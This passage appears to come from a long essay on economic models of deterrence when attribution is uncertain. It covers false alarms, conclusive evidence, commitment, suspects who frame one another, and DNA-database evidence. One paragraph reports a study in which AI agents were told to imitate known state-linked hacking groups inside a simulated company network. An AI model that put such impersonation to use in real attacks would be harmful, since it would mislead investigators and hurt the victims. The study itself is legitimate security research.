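After either upgrade, the defender punishes 53 percent of alarms, down from 67 percent in the baseline, because a smaller risk of punishment now offsets the suspect's gain. Baliga and colleagues state that fewer false alarms make punishment at least as likely after every alarm. Their proof shows this only when violation rates stay the same, and in this example punishment becomes less likely once the suspect adjusts its violation rate.

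Rizzolli and Stanca also expect wrongful punishment to do more damage than missed punishment, but their reason is that people are averse to risk and loss.

The formula 1/(1 + R) holds only for a threshold of 1/2. For a general threshold t, the rate is t / (t + (1 − t) × R). The formula also fails when detection is poor, because the gap cannot exceed the share of violations that set off the alarm. Suppose a defender detects only a quarter of violations and has false alarms in 5 percent of quiet periods. R is 5, better than in the baseline, but a suspect with a gain of 1/3 always violates. Eliminating false alarms would not change that. Halving missed violations would raise detection to 5/8 and cut the violation rate to about 7 percent. A defender that misses most violations should therefore improve detection first.

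### When several allies must agree

Sometimes several governments must agree before any of them retaliates. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) studied a hypothetical coalition of four states that jointly own a deterrent and vote on whether to use it. Each state votes to retaliate with one probability if the adversary has attacked and a lower probability if it has not. Retaliation counts as mistaken whether it follows a false alarm or an attack by somebody else.

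In this model, false alarms don't affect deterrence. The adversary weighs its gain from attacking against the risk of retaliation, and assumes it is safe if it holds back. The coalition follows a fixed, announced rule, so doubts about the evidence never make it hesitate. Mistaken retaliation matters only because it might start a war. Aambø scores each voting rule by subtracting the probability of mistaken retaliation from the probability of correct retaliation. This gives equal weight to retaliating by mistake and failing to retaliate when it is warranted, as Png did.

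By this score, the best rule usually requires two votes out of four. Averaged over 13 settings, it leads to retaliation after 92 percent of attacks and to mistaken retaliation in 12 percent of cases with no attack. Aambø calculates that an attack would then be worthwhile only if its benefit were at least about 11.5 times the loss from retaliation. This calculation leaves out the 12 percent risk that an adversary would face even if it held back. Including that risk lowers the threshold only slightly, to 10 times the loss.

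False alarms matter much more if the coalition can still decide not to act. In one of Aambø's less accurate settings, each state votes to retaliate after 60 percent of attacks and in 20 percent of quiet periods. The table shows what happens if this vote replaces the alarm in the baseline example.

| Votes required | Vote passes after an attack | Vote passes by mistake | Difference (percentage points) | Violation rate |
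|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 59% | 38 | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 64 | 18% |
| 3 | 48% | 3% | 45 | 5% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.2% | 13 | 100% |

Requiring two votes gives the best score, but requiring three gives a much lower violation rate because mistaken votes become rare. If the vote had to be unanimous, the coalition would respond to so few attacks that the suspect would always violate.

These figures assume that the allies make their mistakes independently, which Aambø concedes is highly unlikely because allies share intelligence. If all four relied on the same report and voted alike, the vote would pass by mistake in 20 percent of quiet periods, however many votes the rule required.

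Aambø also assumes that each state votes according to its own evidence. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) explains that a juror who takes this into account may vote to convict despite private doubts. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) recounts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 result that requiring unanimity can therefore make wrongful convictions more likely as juries grow. Four governments are a small jury, but an ally with doubts about the culprit could reason the same way. A stricter voting rule would then prevent fewer mistakes than the table suggests.

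## How more certain evidence can weaken deterrence against a single suspect

Some improvements in evidence make the defender's existing alarms less convincing. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the United States discovering a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. Any intrusion that contains the snippet is certainly North Korea's. But when an intrusion comes from North Korean servers without the snippet, investigators now reason that they would probably have found it if North Korea were responsible. Evidence that used to justify retaliation starts to look like a false alarm, so North Korea has less to fear from violations that leave only that evidence.

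Sandeep Baliga described the same effect to Kellogg Insight, using Russia as the example of a suspect. He said that a defender with better tools responds more harshly to some signals and less harshly to others, and could retaliate less on average.

### When a quarter of violations leave proof

To show that the harm can outweigh the benefit, Baliga and colleagues add such a snippet to the one-suspect baseline. The suspect still gains 1/3 from a violation, and the defender's threshold is still 1/2.

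| Signal | After a violation | In a quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive mark | 1/4 | 0 |
| Ordinary alarm | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Business as usual | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The defender still detects three-quarters of violations and has false alarms as often as before. The only change is that a third of the violations it detects now come with proof.

If the suspect kept violating a quarter of the time, 160 periods would include 40 violations and 120 quiet periods. The violations would produce 10 conclusive marks and 20 ordinary alarms, and the quiet periods would produce 30 ordinary alarms. Only 20 of the 50 ordinary alarms, or 40 percent, would be genuine, which is below the threshold. The defender would therefore punish only on conclusive evidence, and the punishment gap would shrink from 1/3 to 1/4, which is less than the suspect's gain.

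The suspect therefore violates more often, until ordinary alarms are again worth punishing:

1/2 × p = 1/4 × (1 − p), so p = 1/3

The defender, for its part, has to punish just enough ordinary alarms to leave the suspect indifferent. Conclusive marks contribute 1/4 to the gap, and ordinary alarms have to supply the rest:

1/4 + (1/2 − 1/4) × r = 1/3, so r = 1/3

Better evidence has raised the violation rate from 25 to 33 percent and cut the share of ordinary alarms that the defender punishes from two-thirds to one-third. Over 360 periods, the suspect commits 120 violations, which produce 30 conclusive marks and 60 ordinary alarms. The 240 periods without a violation add 60 false alarms. The defender punishes all 30 marked violations and 40 of the 120 ordinary alarms, and half of those 40 punishments are wrong. It punishes in 19 percent of periods, down from 25 percent in the baseline, a drop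 that Baliga suggested might happen.

The suspect is better off because its chance of punishment falls from 50 to 42 percent when it violates and from 17 to 8 percent when it does not, which halves its expected loss. If K is the defender's loss from a violation, the defender's expected loss per period changes from K/4 to K/3 − 1/24, where 1/24 is its gain from punishing with certainty. Baliga and colleagues write that the defender is worse off if K is large enough. In this example, K only has to exceed 1/2, the value of a correct punishment, which it always does in the model.

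### How reliable the mark has to be

The same two conditions give the outcome for a mark of any reliability. Let c be the share of all violations that leave the conclusive mark and would otherwise have set off an ordinary alarm. Ordinary alarms then follow 3/4 − c of violations, and

p = 1 / (4 × (1 − c)) and r = (1/3 − c) / (1/2 − c), as long as c is below 1/3

| Violations that leave the mark (c) | Ordinary alarms punished (r) | Violation rate (p) |
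|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 25% |
| 10% | 58% | 28% |
| 20% | 44% | 31% |
| 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 30% | 17% | 36% |
| Just under 33% | Almost none | Almost 37.5% |
| Over 33% | None | 0 |

Once more than a third of violations leave the mark, the risk of being punished on conclusive evidence alone outweighs what the suspect gains from a violation, so the suspect stops violating. Any ordinary alarm is then false, and the defender can ignore it.

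Below that point, the mark appears often enough that its absence casts doubt on an alarm, but too rarely to deter violations by itself. A partly built capability can therefore do more harm than no capability or a finished one, and the harm is greatest just before the capability becomes effective. A government that watched violations rise as its laboratory improved from 0 to 30 percent would have good reason to cancel the programme, although a little more progress would have stopped the violations.

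The turning point equals the suspect's gain divided by its loss from punishment, so a harsher penalty lowers it. If the defender could impose a penalty just over a third more severe, and preferred to use it when certain of guilt, a mark in 25 percent of violations would be enough to deter the suspect, since 1/4 × 4/3 = 1/3. Baliga and colleagues prove that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal never weakens deterrence in their model, but adding a milder one can, because an unsure defender may use it instead of the stronger weapon.

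The effect also depends on which violations leave the mark. If the marked quarter consisted of violations that the defender used to miss, ordinary alarms would be as convincing as before. The suspect would still violate a quarter of the time, and the defender would gain from punishing the marked cases. Deterrence weakens when the clearest cases are taken out of the pool of ordinary alarms, because a larger share of the remaining alarms are then false.

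### More information, less deterrence

By the standard definition, the new evidence is strictly better than the old. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one source of evidence more informative than another if a person using it can do at least as well in any decision. Equivalently, the less informative source is a garbling of the other. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) describes evidence as garbled if somebody could produce it from the better evidence by discarding detail or adding noise, without knowing anything more about the truth. A defender that filed marked and unmarked alarms together would recover exactly the evidence it had before it knew about the snippet, so the old evidence is a garbling of the new.

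Blackwell's guarantee applies to a decision-maker whose choice does not affect the odds. If the suspect kept violating a quarter of the time, the defender would gain from the mark, because in 160 periods it could punish 10 violations with certainty, each worth 1/2. The defender loses in equilibrium because the suspect responds. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives a familiar example of such a loss, in which moving first is an advantage and the player who moves second is worse off for seeing the first move. Baliga and colleagues believe they were the first to show that a Blackwell improvement can hurt the defender in an inspection game.

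Other Blackwell improvements reduce violations. Suppose investigators learned to recognise a harmless cause in half of all false alarms, rather than a mark of guilt in some violations. The violation rate would fall from 25 to 14 percent, as it did in the earlier example when false alarms were halved. The remaining alarms would be stronger evidence of a violation, whereas they become weaker evidence when investigators can prove guilt in some cases.

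Baliga and colleagues' general condition is that extra information undermines deterrence where the probability of punishing is concave in the probability of guilt. A curve is concave where it bends downwards, so the average of two points on it lies below the curve. In the example, the old alarm meant a 50 percent probability of guilt, and the defender punished it two-thirds of the time. At the old violation rate, the mark splits these alarms into one-sixth that are certainly genuine and five-sixths that are only 40 percent likely to be genuine. The average probability of guilt is still 50 percent, but the defender now punishes all of the first group and none of the second, instead of two-thirds of each.

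This condition is not quite sufficient, because a guilty suspect is more likely than an innocent one to produce the stronger evidence. Writing g for the probability of guilt after a signal and r(g) for the probability that the defender then punishes, the formula for the punishment gap becomes

punishment gap = average of (g − p) × r(g) over all signals, divided by p × (1 − p)

Blackwell's paper includes a test, credited to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, by which evidence is more informative if and only if it gives at least as high an average for every convex function, meaning one that bends upwards. At a given violation rate, more informative evidence therefore narrows the gap where (g − p) × r(g) is concave and widens it where that product is convex. For example, if r(g) were the square root of g, the probability of punishing would be concave everywhere, but the product would be convex,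 so better evidence would always strengthen deterrence. Better evidence can weaken deterrence only if the punishment curve bends downwards sharply enough to outweigh the fact that the guilty leave stronger evidence.

More certain evidence can weaken deterrence when the existing evidence is only just strong enough to justify punishment. With stronger evidence, it may have no effect. Suppose an alarm means a 95 percent probability of guilt, and investigators then learn to look for a new mark whose absence lowers that to 90 percent. A defender with a 70 percent threshold punishes either way, so the suspect's incentives do not change. Baliga and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that pursuing too much certainty is "usually a mistake" because a defender that is almost sure already punishes nearly every time.

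### How far the result depends on exact payoffs

In the example, both sides know each other's payoffs exactly and randomise. A tiny change in reliability can then cut the violation rate from 37.5 percent to zero. Real governments know less about each other. Suppose instead that the suspect's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 is its loss from punishment, and that the defender's threshold is also uncertain. The table shows the violation rate before and after a quarter of violations begin to leave a conclusive mark.

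| Defender's threshold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 70% | 50% | 54% |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 60% to 80% | 54% | 58% |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 100% | 63% | 60% |

Violations rise even in the middle row, where nobody randomises because a suspect with a given gain and a defender with a given threshold each have a definite best choice. The increase is about half as large as in the original example, and in the bottom row violations fall. When thresholds vary that widely, the chance of punishment after a somewhat weaker alarm falls only from 73 to 59 percent, and the certain punishment of marked violations more than makes up for the drop. The missing clue therefore does the most harm when the defender's standard of proof is firm and widely known.

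Uncertainty about the suspect's gain also makes violations decline slowly instead of collapsing suddenly. With a threshold of exactly 70 percent, a mark has no effect until it appears in a sixth of violations, because the defender still finds ordinary alarms convincing enough to punish every time. The violation rate then climbs from 50 percent to a peak of about 62 percent, when 38 percent of violations leave the mark. It returns to 50 percent only when half of them do, so a partly built capability is still harmful over a wide range.

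All these calculations assume that the suspect cannot remove the mark. A suspect that could always remove it without any drawback would do so. The defender would then expect no mark even from a guilty suspect, so finding none would not change its estimate of the suspect's guilt.

### Binding the defender in advance

The defender in the example is worse off because it cannot stop itself from acting on what it has learned. If it could commit to a rule for punishing, more informative evidence could not hurt it, because the rule could treat marked and unmarked alarms alike. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, state the same principle for contracts between a firm's owner and its manager. If the two can rule out renegotiation, observing more cannot hurt them, because they can leave the extra information out of the contract.

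Although the mark raised violations without commitment, a committed defender can usually do better by using it than by ignoring it. In the baseline, punishing just over two-thirds of alarms stops violations, but it also punishes an innocent suspect in about 17 percent of periods. If a quarter of violations leave a mark, the defender can deter just as well by threatening certain punishment for marked violations and punishing slightly more than a third of ordinary alarms. This cuts wrongful punishment to about 8 percent of periods.

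Commitment can also deter violations without changing how the inspector randomises. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studied an inspector with a limited number of inspections, for example one who must prevent the theft of nuclear material. If the inspector has one inspection for two periods, and the penalty is as large as the reward for a successful violation, it should inspect in the first period a third of the time. The inspected party then expects the same payoff from violating at once as from waiting, and without commitment it randomises between the two. If the inspector commits to the same schedule, the inspected party obeys the law for as long as an inspection remains.

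Baliga and colleagues prove that commitment never increases violations, and that after at least one signal, a committed defender punishes at least as often as it would without commitment. But they also give an example in which it punishes less often after another signal. In the example, a single suspect has an opportunity to commit a violation half the time. Its gain is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1, and the defender's threshold is equally likely to be 40 or 80 percent. A strong signal follows half of violations and a sixth of quiet periods. An intermediate signal appears a third of the time in both cases, so it contains no information about guilt.

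Without commitment, the suspect violates at every opportunity, and the prior probability of a violation is 50 percent. A defender with the 40 percent threshold therefore punishes after both the intermediate and the strong signal, even though punishing after the intermediate signal deters nobody. The punishment gap is 1/6. With commitment, the defender stops punishing after the intermediate signal and punishes after the strong signal 75 percent of the time instead of 50. The gap rises to 1/4, just enough to deter the suspect when its gain is low.

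The suspect then violates at half of its opportunities instead of all of them. Baliga and colleagues give the old rate as 1 and the new rate as 1/4, but the probabilities of guilt in their appendix show that the 1/4 is a share of all periods, including those without an opportunity. Measured over all periods, the rate falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

Committing to a punishment rule is hard because, if the rule deters well, most of the alarms left to punish are false. Baliga and colleagues suggest that armed forces can partly commit themselves by announcing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it, or by authorising commanders in advance to retaliate without civilian approval. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes laws and automated algorithms to bind a state to a plan for signalling its resolve, but leaves the state free to back down when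 challenged. A rule that triggered punishment automatically would remove that freedom, even in cases where the evidence might be weak.

### Choosing not to know

A defender that cannot commit to punishing may still be able to avoid learning things that would weaken its resolve. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) showed that cheaper information about an agent's performance can make it harder for the principal, who employs the agent, to commit to threats. In the model, as Dewatripont and Maskin summarise it, the agent chooses how hard to work in each of two periods, and the principal may learn the agent's ability in between. A principal that never learns it can more credibly threaten to punish poor results, so the agent works harder in the first period. An employer who discovered that a worker was capable might want to keep the worker despite a bad first year, and a worker who expected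 this would have less reason to make an effort. The snippet example differs in that the defender's doubts come from failing to find something, rather than from learning something that makes punishment unattractive.

A defender can credibly remain ignorant if finding out requires preparation. Dewatripont and Maskin note that an owner who does not have an investment monitored from the start may be unable to work out later what happened. A defender could similarly decide not to build a detector that would find marks in only a fifth of violations. This works only while nobody else builds one, because an ally or a private security firm that published the mark would create the same doubts.

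The other way to avoid the harm is to keep the improvement secret. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that apparent losses from extra information come from comparing the equilibria of two different games. When both situations are part of one larger game and only one player becomes better informed, that player cannot end up worse off. In the snippet example, a secret mark would be worth 1/32 per period to the defender.

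Keeping the mark secret would probably not preserve deterrence for long. At the old violation rate, ordinary alarms are no longer convincing enough to justify punishment, so the suspect would face punishment after a quarter of its violations instead of half. It could notice from experience that violations had become safer and start committing more, without ever learning that the mark existed.

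## How clearer evidence about one actor can embolden others

When there are several suspects, evidence about one changes how the defender sees the rest. At most one suspect can be guilty of a given violation, so the suspects' probabilities of guilt and the probability of a false alarm add up to 100 percent. When one suspect seems more likely to be guilty, the others seem less likely to be, so they face less punishment and have more reason to commit violations.

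Baliga and colleagues call this effect strategic complementarity, meaning that when one party does more of something, the others want to do more of it too. In their model, only the defender's uncertainty connects the suspects, so perfect evidence would remove the connection. The suspects do not cooperate or gain from one another's violations.

### Suspicion is relative

Suppose a defender punishes an actor only when it is at least 70 percent sure of that actor's guilt. Each year it detects 16 similar intrusions, 12 by B and 4 by A, but cannot tell them apart. Each is 75 percent likely to be B's, so the defender punishes B. If A doubles its intrusions to 8, B's share falls to 12 in 20, or 60 percent, and the defender punishes nobody. B can now intrude without being punished, so it has a reason to do so more often.

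A's extra intrusions also give the defender more chances to blame B by mistake, but that risk does not affect B's punishment gap, as with Lando's mistakes of identity in court.

A defender therefore cannot ignore minor suspects, because if it blamed every attack on the most aggressive one, the others could attack without fear of punishment. Baliga and colleagues prove that when the evidence is equally good for every suspect, those with more to gain attack more often but also face a wider punishment gap. These suspects pass up some opportunities that a less aggressive suspect would take, so attack rates differ less than the suspects' gains alone would suggest.

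MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* reports that Wolitzky sees the same pattern in pollution. If many firms pollute a river, singling one out for punishment can embolden the rest.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

If violations encourage more violations, there could be two stable outcomes, one peaceful and one lawless. Some economic models of crime waves have several stable outcomes because more crime overstretches the police, which makes further crime safer. In these models, the same city could settle at either a low or a high crime rate.

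Unlike police time, suspicion depends on how the suspects compare with one another. If every suspect doubled its violation rate, none would look more innocent than before. False alarms would make up a smaller share of all alarms, so the defender would punish at least as readily, and the suspects would have no reason to keep up the higher rate.

The proof by contradiction of Theorem 2, the test for improvements in evidence, also works when suspects' violation rates rise by different proportions. The suspect whose rate rose by the largest proportion would look at least as guilty as before, so it would have no reason to violate more often. However, a single equilibrium can change a lot when the evidence changes.

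### Better detection that mixes up the suspects

In Baliga and colleagues' example of this, Iran is the defender, with a threshold of 75 percent, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the suspects. Over 90 periods, each suspect has 30 opportunities to attack, and in the other 30 periods nobody has one. With the loss from punishment again set at 1, Israel gains 1/2 from an attack at a fifth of its opportunities and 1 at the rest. Saudi Arabia gains 1/4 at half of its opportunities and 1 at the other half.

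At first, two-thirds of Israeli attacks look Israeli to Iran, and it misses the rest. A third of Saudi attacks look Saudi, a third look Israeli, and Iran misses the other third. There are no false alarms, so only Saudi attacks look Saudi.

Iran punishes whichever country an attack appears to come from, so the punishment gap is 2/3 for Israel and 1/3 for Saudi Arabia. These gaps are large enough to deter each country when its gain from attacking is low. Israel attacks at 24 of its 30 opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 15 of its 30. Israel carried out 16 of the 21 attacks that appear Israeli, so the probability that it is guilty of such an attack is 76 percent, just above the threshold.

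Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. If nobody changed their behaviour, 13 attacks would now look Saudi, 5 of them by Saudi Arabia and 8 by Israel. Saudi Arabia's probability of guilt after such an attack falls from 100 to 38 percent, and Israel's is 62 percent. Both are too low for Iran to punish either country.

Saudi Arabia used to face punishment only when its attacks looked Saudi. It now faces none, so it attacks at all 30 opportunities. Ten of its attacks look Israeli, up from 5, which leaves Israel responsible for only 16 of the 26 attacks that look Israeli (62 percent). Iran therefore stops punishing those attacks as well. Israel, no longer facing punishment, also attacks at every opportunity. This raises its share of the attacks that look Israeli to 67 percent, which is still too low for Iran to resume punishment.

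| Stage | Israeli attacks | Saudi attacks | Israel's guilt after an apparent Israeli attack | Saudi guilt after an apparent Saudi attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old evidence | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 16/21 = 76% | 5/5 = 100% |
| New evidence, same behaviour | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 16/21 = 76% | 5/13 = 38% |
| Saudi Arabia responds | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 16/26 = 62% | 10/18 = 56% |
| Israel responds | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 20/30 = 67% | 10/20 = 50% |

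The first and last rows give Baliga and colleagues' probabilities for the old and new equilibria, and the middle rows follow from Bayes' rule. In the new equilibrium, Iran detects 83 percent of attacks, up from 67 percent. But the number of attacks rises from 39 to 60, the most that the opportunities allow, and the number of times Iran punishes falls from 26 to zero.

Unlike the conclusive mark in the single-suspect example, Iran's new evidence is not more informative than its old evidence in Blackwell's sense. An attack that looked Saudi used to prove Saudi guilt, and Iran cannot recover that proof by discarding detail from the new evidence. Iran now misses fewer violations, but more of the ones it detects are ambiguous.

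How far deterrence collapses depends on Iran's threshold and on how many Israeli attacks look Saudi. If the threshold were 60 percent, Saudi Arabia would still attack at every opportunity, but Iran would keep punishing apparent Israeli attacks and Israel would attack no more than before. At the original threshold, deterrence would suffer even if only one in 12 Israeli attacks came to look Saudi. Israel would then attack at every opportunity, and Saudi Arabia would attack at three-quarters of its opportunities.

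The outcome is different if Iran identifies the newly detected attacks correctly. If it learned to recognise half of the 8 missed Israeli attacks as Israeli, Israel would be responsible for 20 of 25 apparent Israeli attacks, or 80 percent. Israel's punishment gap would widen from 2/3 to 5/6, and Saudi Arabia's would stay the same. Neither country would attack more often, which is consistent with the general result on detecting violations whose perpetrator is clear.

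### Proof that one suspect is a habitual offender

New evidence can also change the defender's view of who usually attacks, without making any two suspects' attacks harder to tell apart. For example, published proof that A was behind most past intrusions would change q(i) in Bayes' formula, the defender's initial suspicion of suspect i. The confusion in the Iranian example instead changes P(s | i violates), the probability of signal s after an attack by suspect i.

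In the earlier example of a trace through servers in B, a defender that thought A and B equally likely culprits put B's probability of guilt at 82 percent. A defender that knew A committed 80 percent of intrusions put it at 53 percent. If the defender punishes B only when that probability reaches 70 percent, publishing A's record could therefore let B escape punishment for intrusions that leave the trace.

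Sandeep Baliga told Kellogg Insight that if signs of a Russian attack make the United States more likely to blame Russia for later attacks, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

This is an inference from the model, not one of its theorems. Baliga and colleagues prove that if one suspect becomes more aggressive, meaning it tends to gain more from violating, every suspect violates at least as often as before. Everyone in the model already knows how aggressive each suspect tends to be, so there is no hidden record to reveal.

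The inference is plausible if the defender had underestimated A and the other suspects see the defender change its mind. But A would then face more punishment and might violate less, which would give the others less cover. In the theorem, A attacks more on balance because it has more to gain, whereas exposure changes only what others know about A. Total violations could therefore rise or fall. Published evidence may also describe A's methods, which would help investigators distinguish its attacks from those of other suspects.

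The two problems call for different remedies. If a defender has started to confuse suspects, it needs to identify them more accurately, or at least keep new cases separate from old ones. A defender that has exposed a habitual offender needs to deter that offender, because other attackers lose their cover as the offender's attacks become rarer.

### Who is worth imitating

Suspects can also plant evidence that points to somebody else, which is called a false-flag operation. Baliga and colleagues extend their model to let a suspect choose whom to imitate. They find that, other things being equal, the suspect more often imitates actors that are more aggressive or easier to detect, identify or copy.

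An attacker that forges evidence draws less suspicion when it imitates an actor whose attacks are easier to trace, because more genuine evidence already points to that actor. Suppose A and B each commit 20 attacks, and investigators correctly trace 18 of A's and 10 of B's. A third actor, M, commits 5 attacks and can make them look like the work of either. M would be responsible for 22 percent of the attacks that point to A if it posed as A (5 of 23), but 33 percent of those that point to B if it posed as B (5 of 15).

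Making an actor more traceable can thus raise the value of framing it, but only if the actor keeps attacking. If better tracing led A to cut its attacks from 20 to 10, investigators would trace 9 of those 10 to A, and M would be responsible for 5 of the 14 attacks attributed to A, or 36 percent. Posing as B would then be safer. Framing the same actor too often also makes M's forgeries less convincing, so in equilibrium M may divide them among several actors.

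Known cases fit this pattern. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its hack of Sony Pictures. Russian hackers also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East, according to the US National Security Agency. More recently, *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage* (Palmer, 2026) reported a warning from the security company NCC Group that state-backed hackers were posing as ransomware gangs, which typically lock up a victim's data and demand payment.

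These imitators chose actors with a record of attacks, as the model predicts. Baliga and colleagues go further and write that North Korea's and Iran's activity helped to make Russia more aggressive. The cases do not establish that, because Russia might have attacked anyway and chosen the best available disguise. Investigators also saw through the disguise in these cases, and cases where it worked may look different.

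Imitation can help the actor being imitated. In 2009, researchers uncovered GhostNet, an operation originating in China that had infiltrated government and commercial networks around the world. They suspected the Chinese state but noted that another state might have operated from China to mislead observers. In a 2018 draft of their paper, Baliga and colleagues argue that China's reputation attracts other hackers to Chinese computers, which makes it easier for China to deny its own attacks. They suggest this is a key reason the United States has been reluctant to retaliate.

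Artificial intelligence could make it easier for attackers to imitate one another. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instructed AI agents to behave like five known state-linked hacking groups. In the ten experiments where the agents took over a simulated company network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques they used matched the published profile of the group they were imitating. Matching a published profile is easier than deceiving an investigator who also has unpublished evidence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI could also help investigators attribute attacks by processing large amounts of complex information, although attackers who share tools or copy one another's style would make attribution harder.

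Some imitators, which the 2018 draft calls provocateurs, may want the defender to punish the actor they are framing. The complementarity still holds with two suspects, and both attack more often as the provocateur gains more from the other's punishment. It can fail when there are three or more. Suppose a provocateur wants the defender to punish C, but B starts to attack more often. B becomes more suspect and C less so, which makes it harder to get C punished and may discourage the provocateur from attacking.

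### Punishing the most deterrable

The US Defense Department said in its 2018 cyber strategy that it would focus on states that could pose strategic threats, particularly China and Russia. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky argue in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* that the United States should threaten the most deterrable adversaries instead of the most aggressive. An adversary is deterrable if its attacks are easy to attribute and it responds strongly to punishment. Its attacks may be easy to attribute because it has limited technology or because nobody imitates it, and it may respond strongly to punishment because its own networks are vulnerable. In *Deterrence in Cyberspace*, Bueno de Mesquita summarizes these conditions as being detectable and responsive to incentives.

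The advice comes from the version of the model in which the defender can commit to a rule. There, the deterrent benefit of a slightly stronger threat against suspect i after signal s is proportional to

(chance that i's gain is near its tipping point) × [P(s | i violates) − P(s | nobody violates)] × (defender's loss from a violation by i)

The tipping point is the gain from an attack at which the suspect is indifferent between attacking and holding back. A slightly stronger threat won't deter a suspect whose gain is far above that point, and a suspect whose gain is far below it already holds back.

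In the Iranian example, Israel is the more aggressive suspect, but Saudi Arabia is easier to deter. A punishment gap just above 1/4 stops half of Saudi Arabia's potential attacks, while a gap just above 1/2 stops only a fifth of Israel's. Deterring Saudi Arabia also helps to deter Israel, because attacks that appear to be Israeli are then easier to attribute.

After the change in Iran's evidence, Iran could restore the old attack rates by committing to punish Saudi Arabia for slightly more than three-quarters of apparent Saudi attacks. Eight in 13 of those punishments would hit the wrong country. In the model, Iran would still be better off because it would prevent so many attacks. This result is in tension with another of the policy essay's recommendations, that a defender should commit to punishing less after particularly ambiguous attacks. Baliga and colleagues' theorems show that such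 restraint can be right, but not that it always is.

In the model, a mistaken punishment carries a fixed loss and nobody strikes back. The case for restraint is stronger if such a mistake can start a wider conflict. The essay describes a hypothetical case in which Iranian hackers steal plans for an American fighter jet through a server in China, using North Korean coding techniques. The United States disables Chinese military networks in response, China attacks Washington's electricity supply, and the exchange ends with an American missile strike on a Chinese military computer facility.

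A defender's ability to commit to its threats also weakens the link between one suspect's aggression and another's. If A becomes more aggressive, a defender that can commit may strengthen its threats against B as well, so B does not necessarily attack more.

### Whether states calculate this closely

The chain of reactions in the Iranian example requires Saudi Arabia to know that Iran now detects more Israeli attacks and that these attacks look Saudi. It also requires Israel to foresee how Saudi Arabia will respond and how that response will affect Iran's confidence. Governments rarely know so much about one another's forensics. They might reach the same outcome by trial and error, but this would take longer, and the defender's methods could change again in the meantime.

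Defenders may also be less calculating than Baliga and colleagues' model assumes. In the model, a desire for revenge only lowers the defender's threshold for retaliating, which strengthens deterrence. But an angry public may demand action against a country it already dislikes, regardless of the evidence. Other suspects could then attack and expect that country to be blamed.

The Stimson Center (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, describes cyber deterrence as primarily "a question of political resolve" rather than technology. It notes that private companies can help with attribution, but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. If suspects expect a government to do nothing even when it knows who attacked, they have little need to hide behind one another, and whether the government can tell their attacks apart would hardly affect their behaviour.

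## What happened when attribution improved: DNA databases, experiments and cyber conflict

The predictions so far rest on assumptions about how suspects and defenders behave. The best evidence on whether those assumptions are right comes from DNA databases, which store the genetic profiles of known offenders so that police can compare them with DNA from blood, saliva or skin cells found at a crime scene.

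Police usually know that a burglary or assault has happened, but not who did it. With a DNA database, they can identify offenders who would not otherwise have been suspects, and a good match rarely points to the wrong person. Such a change should never increase crime under Theorem 3 of Baliga and colleagues' model, because it exposes only the offender to more punishment.

### Released prisoners in seven US states

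Colorado began collecting DNA from some sex offenders in 1988, and by 1999 every US state had a database. States later added other kinds of offender, each from a fixed date. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, Doleac (2017) used these dates to compare men released from prison in the year before an expansion with men released in the year after. The two groups' records predicted about the same risk of reoffending, but the share of serious violent offenders who had to give a sample rose from 36 percent in the first group to 81 percent in the second.

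Doleac's data came from seven states and covered about 50,000 releases of serious violent offenders. Of those released before a DNA database expansion, 27 percent had a new conviction within five years. Having to give a DNA sample lowered that figure by 4.5 percentage points, or about a sixth. For serious property offenders, the figure fell by 2.4 points from 38 percent. That drop shrank to about one point, which could be due to chance, once Doleac accounted for the month of release.

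An effective database should make offenders commit fewer crimes but also make them easier to convict when they do, so the drop in convictions understates deterrence. An earlier version of the study, Doleac (2012), found the opposite net effect. Violent offenders with a profile were more likely to return to prison than similar offenders without one, which suggested that detection outweighed deterrence.

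Reported crime avoids this problem, because victims report crimes whether or not the police solve them. But states with more crime also collect more profiles, which could make databases appear to increase crime. Doleac therefore predicted each database's size from the dates of its expansions and the state's conviction and prison figures for 1999. Using these predictions, Doleac estimated that the average database's growth between 2000 and 2010 cut violent crime by 7 to 45 percent and property crime by 5 to 35 percent. These ranges are wide, but even the smallest effect would make DNA profiling a cheap way to prevent crime. Doleac puts the cost of preventing one more serious offence at less than $600, compared with about $7,600 through longer prison sentences.

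### Fast and slow charges in Denmark

In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, published by the American Economic Association in October 2021, Anker, Doleac and Landersø found a way to separate deterrence from detection. Until May 2005, Danish police could add people to the DNA database only if they were suspected of the gravest crimes and the profile was essential to an investigation. A reform then let police add anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. Summer holidays delayed the change, but by October police were registering almost 40 percent of charged men, up from 4 percent.

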